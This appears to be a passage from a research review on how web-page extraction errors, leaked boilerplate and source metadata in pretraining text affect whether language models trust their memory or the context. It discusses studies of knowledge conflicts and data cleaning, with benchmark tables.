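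To illustrate the fourth assumption, suppose that a tenth of pages are visibly garbled and have an error rate of 9.1%, while the rest have a rate of 0.1%, for an average of 1%. A model that can't tell the two kinds apart should trust its memory over any page when its confidence in that memory is above 99%. A model that can tell them apart should use a threshold of 90.9% for garbled pages and 99.9% for clean ones. Training on garbled text would then lower the model's trust in garbled pages and leave its trust in clean ones almost unchanged.

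Scepticism could also affect only a limited number of facts. When Kim and colleagues raised the number of people to 100,000 or more, their model never learned to recall them and depended on the context throughout. The web contains far more facts than any model can store, so for most of them the model's memory will be too weak to override the context.

### Extraction errors that create false statements

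Some extraction errors put wrong facts on a page. An HTML extractor copies characters exactly, so it rarely changes a number, but it can change what the number refers to.

Flattened tables are the clearest case. In the baking table from earlier, the lemon cake's 50 minutes seemed to belong to the 23 cm tin. If the recipe's text gives a different time for that tin, the extracted document contradicts itself. Li and colleagues found damaged tables in their samples but didn't count how many gave false readings.

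Product pages can go wrong in a similar way. Imagine that Hilltop Kitchen sells an enamel pot and recommends a steel one underneath. The steel pot's name is a link, so an extractor removes it but keeps the description:

```
Enamel Pot, 3 litres
Dishwasher safe. Not suitable for induction hobs.
Suitable for all hobs, including induction.
```

An extractor can introduce a contradiction even when every word it keeps comes from the page. Such errors seem plausible on shop pages, where Foley found that filter panels mixed in with the products cause extraction errors. Some shops also keep product details in a block of structured data that many extractors skip, so an extractor may miss the correct specifications while keeping those of a neighbouring product.

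Outdated sidebars and footers are a third source. If the owner of Hilltop Kitchen announces a new shop address but never updates the footer, the old address stays in the extracted text when the footer isn't removed. Good extraction would remove it, but WebMainBench's rules, which Liu and colleagues follow, also exclude automatically generated timestamps. If a 2019 comment and a 2025 comment on the same page disagree about opening hours, a perfect extraction by those rules keeps both claims and deletes the dates that explain the disagreement.

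The position of an error probably matters too. In the biographies, the false value came before the correct one, so a model could predict the correct value from memory but not by copying. A footer usually comes last. If it contains an outdated address, the model can't predict that address from the article above or from an accurate memory, so it gains nothing by distrusting the article. Only wrong text that comes before a correct statement produces the effect that Kim and colleagues observed.

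None of the extraction benchmarks described earlier counts false statements, and word-level F1 can't detect a swapped value because it ignores word order. Researchers who build parsers for scanned pages and PDFs have come closer to measuring such errors. *ParseBench-2* (2026) grades errors by severity, and its critical errors include a wrong digit, a misspelled name and a missing "not". *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) gives examples of a parser assigning payment percentages to the wrong items and making a software timeout ten times too long. Many of these errors come from misreading an image, which HTML extractors don't do, but misassigning the percentages is much like shifting a table cell.

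Shifted values matter when a model has to use them. Sundararajan, Sripada and Reiter (2024), in *Improving Factual Accuracy of Neural Table-to-Text Output by Addressing Input Problems*, annotated 1,837 short texts that models had written from tables about politics. They traced many of the factual errors to problems in the input, such as headers matched with the wrong values, and correcting the input reduced factual errors by 52–76%. The study concerns tables in the prompt, not in the training data.

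Extraction errors also differ from the biographies because they are systematic. A template rule that shifts one column shifts it on every page of the site. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) suggests that this could be worse than random error. In its experiments, training documents gave contradictory answers to the same question. An 86-million-parameter model favoured correct answers over random errors, though smaller ones did no better than chance. When the false answers followed a learnable pattern, larger models' preference for correct answers fell from 5 points above chance to 7 below. A model trained on consistently shifted tables might therefore learn the wrong values as facts instead of learning that tables are unreliable.

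Someone could measure the problem directly by taking pages that state the same fact in a table and in a sentence, then counting how often the two contradict each other before and after extraction.

### Irrelevant context

Since most leaked boilerplate is irrelevant rather than false, experiments on irrelevant context may be a better guide to its effects. Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026), in *Contrast Matters*, fine-tuned four open models, mainly on translation from English, with up to five worked examples in each training prompt. They varied only how they chose the examples:

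| Examples in the training prompts | Result |
|---|---|
| Random | The model gains little from a closely related example |
| Most similar to the sentence to translate | Weaker when no close example exists, and more prone to copy blindly |
| A mixture of both | Among the best at all levels of similarity |

With random examples, the models' ability to learn from the prompt fell steadily during fine-tuning. When a close match was available, they did worse than models fine-tuned with no examples. The prompts contained no errors, but the examples rarely helped, and the models learned to do without them. Similarly, in the packing experiments, models trained with random documents in their windows were worse at in-context learning.

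This probably doesn't apply directly to menus, because most of the text before any given word on a typical web page is useful, even if the page has a short menu. A page with a menu and an article is closer to the mixture, in which the model has to identify the relevant part of its context. Some prompts in that mixture had a single related example among random ones. A small amount of leaked boilerplate might even be good practice, though nobody has tested this. WET text, where about half the words can be boilerplate, could have a different effect.

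Irrelevant text can also affect a finished model. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) found that adding it to a prompt flips answers to individual questions in ways that average accuracy hides. The paper observed this effect in a version of Olmo 3 at several stages of training. That result doesn't show which training text, if any, makes a model more resistant to irrelevant text.

### The warning about aggressive cleaning

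Kim and colleagues warn that extensive deduplication and balancing of training data may weaken a model's ability to combine memory and context. The warning follows from their results, but it applies to less of the usual pipeline than it seems to. The repetition that mattered was the same fact restated in different words within one document. Deduplication mostly removes copies in different documents, and paraphrases pass Gopher's limits on repeated lines and phrases. Removing copies of popular pages could distribute facts more evenly, and a more even distribution made models worse at using context in the biography experiments, but facts on the web would still be very unevenly distributed.

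Removing menus takes away none of the three ingredients, but dropping tables or summary boxes could take away at least one of them, since these often restate what the text says. By this reasoning, losing content is more of a concern than removing boilerplate thoroughly.

The measured gains from cleaning are clearer. Yu and colleagues trained models on text from the same 18 million pages, cleaned in different ways. The table shows the models' overall CORE scores and their averages on CORE's three reading comprehension tasks, which require using a passage in the prompt.

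| Text | CORE, 1.4 billion parameters | Reading | CORE, 2.8 billion parameters | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| resiliparse, no cleaning | 22.5 | 15.7 | 28.0 | 24.4 |
| C4 rules | 21.4 | 2.3 | 24.1 | 12.0 |
| FineWeb rules | 23.0 | 8.5 | 27.9 | 18.7 |
| RefinedWeb rules | 25.3 | 19.7 | 30.1 | 22.7 |
| UltraX | 26.2 | 21.6 | 30.6 | 22.5 |
| ReScraper | 27.3 | 20.4 | 31.8 | 24.4 |

ReScraper's cleaning raised the overall score by 4.8 points for the smaller model and 3.8 for the larger one. But it didn't improve the larger model's reading score, and every set of fixed cleaning rules lowered that score. This is roughly what we would expect if harsh cleaning damaged the use of context.

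However, a shortage of text and the resulting repetition could explain much of the loss more simply. The C4 rules left only 5 billion tokens, so the larger model went through them 11 times, compared with about three times for the uncleaned text. A language model used to review the filtering classified 31–65% of the pages dropped by each rule as worth keeping. The average is also noisy because it covers only three tasks. The scores are a reason to check reading comprehension when choosing filters, but not to leave errors in the text.

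Even in the biographies, context use got worse as contradictions rose above 1%. A developer who wants a more sceptical model would do better to add contradictions in later training, where the developer can control their number and kind, than to rely on extraction errors.

### When a document contradicts a finished model

Earlier studies disagreed about how often trained models follow a false document. In one, models kept their own answer about 47% of the time, while in another they followed the document about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata (2026) argues in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* that results like these depend on which of three situations the model is in.

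In the first situation, a model receives a document and a question, and the quality of the document matters most. The study with the 47% figure swapped one name in an otherwise unchanged passage, which left clues that something was wrong, while the other study used fluent passages written to support the false answer. In the second situation, the model's own answer is also an option, and the result depends on how well the model knows the fact. In the third, the task specifies which source to use.

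Jeripity Venkata put 450 questions to five chat models, with a false statement in the prompt. Given only the statement, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the two models had already answered and were then told that a new source disagreed, the rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. In this second situation, all five models followed the false statement less often on well-known subjects. Llama 4 Maverick followed it in 84.6% of cases about the least-known subjects and 53.8% of those about the best-known. When the prompt told the models to use their own knowledge, they followed the false statement in 6–71% of cases, depending on the model.

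The results partly fit the simple rule, because a well-known subject means a higher q. But in the first situation, four of the five models followed the statement almost regardless of how well they had learned the fact. They seem to have treated the statement as part of the task instead of as evidence to weigh. All five had been through instruction tuning, so their behaviour is weak evidence about their web text.

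A model has some chance of detecting a shifted table cell because, like a swapped name, the value clashes with everything around it. A complete but outdated article is coherent, so it gives no such clue. Li, Chen and Tong (2025) report in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* that even base models, without instruction tuning, almost always gave the false answer when a coherent paragraph supported it. They also found that the same attention heads can favour memory in one kind of conflict and the context in another, so a model probably has no single level of trust in the context that noisy text could raise or lower.

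### Signs of quality and source

A careful reader would estimate p separately for each source. Models can learn to do something similar if their training text shows them which sources are right. In an experiment from *Taken out of context* (2023), two invented news outlets gave conflicting descriptions of chatbots, and further training examples agreed with one outlet more often than the other. The fine-tuned models learned to give answers that matched the more reliable outlet's descriptions.

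The evidence is mixed for models without such training. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) found that 13 open models preferred claims from governments and newspapers to claims from individuals and social media, but that repeating the weaker source's claim could reverse the preference. This is a concern for pages that print the same text several times. However, *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) showed that the effect of repetition levels off, and that some answers never change however often the prompt repeats a false one.

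Models also have trouble acting on what they recognise. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), they were fairly good at choosing between a reliable and an unreliable source that disagreed. When given only unreliable sources and told to ignore them, every model still failed more than 35% of the time, and most repeated the bad information nearly every time. *Metadata, Structure, or Strategy?* (2026) reports that models almost never used labels saying where a passage came from, even when prompted to. The paper suggests that ordinary training never requires a model to predict whether a source is reliable.

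Models don't reliably adjust for a source's stated error rate. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), the share of questions on which Gemma followed a wrong hint rose from 1.3% to 58.6% as the hint's stated reliability rose from 20% to 90%, while GPT-5.4 hardly responded to the change. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) found that Gemma and Qwen moved towards a suggested answer even when the prompt said its source was right 0% of the time, although by Bayes' rule they should have moved away from it.

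One remedy is to attach the source to each document during training. As earlier sections explained, web addresses speed up training and help a model separate useful facts from junk. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, random codes worked as well as real addresses, provided that each site kept the same code. The benefit to training therefore came from identifying which documents came from the same site, not from any meaning in the address.

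The trained model did respond to real web addresses, though. On a test of everyday knowledge, it scored 60.9% when the address of a trivia site came before the question and 53.6% when the address was for the message board 4chan. It may have learned that the trivia site is more often right, or only that quiz questions and their answers look like that site's text. None of the test questions came with a contradictory document, so the experiment can't distinguish trust in the site from a match in style.

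Models can pick up some signs of quality without labels. *Beyond URLs* put the same five meaningless tokens in front of every document, and the trained model's attention to those tokens differed between good and bad documents. A model could use such signals to trust garbled pages less, though this hasn't been shown. That possibility supports the objection that models mostly learn from noise to be cautious about noise.

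More developers are now keeping this information. According to *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the large open model of that name trained on documents labelled with their type, language, domain and source. *KoCo* (2026) adds a description of how stable each document's knowledge is over time, which might help with outdated pages. *MAPLE* (2026) tested location labels on news text and found a modest but consistent benefit from including them in training and not only in the prompt. Most of the benefit probably came from the web address, which names the outlet and often the country. Common Crawl stores that address with every page, but pipelines that pass on only the extracted text discard it.
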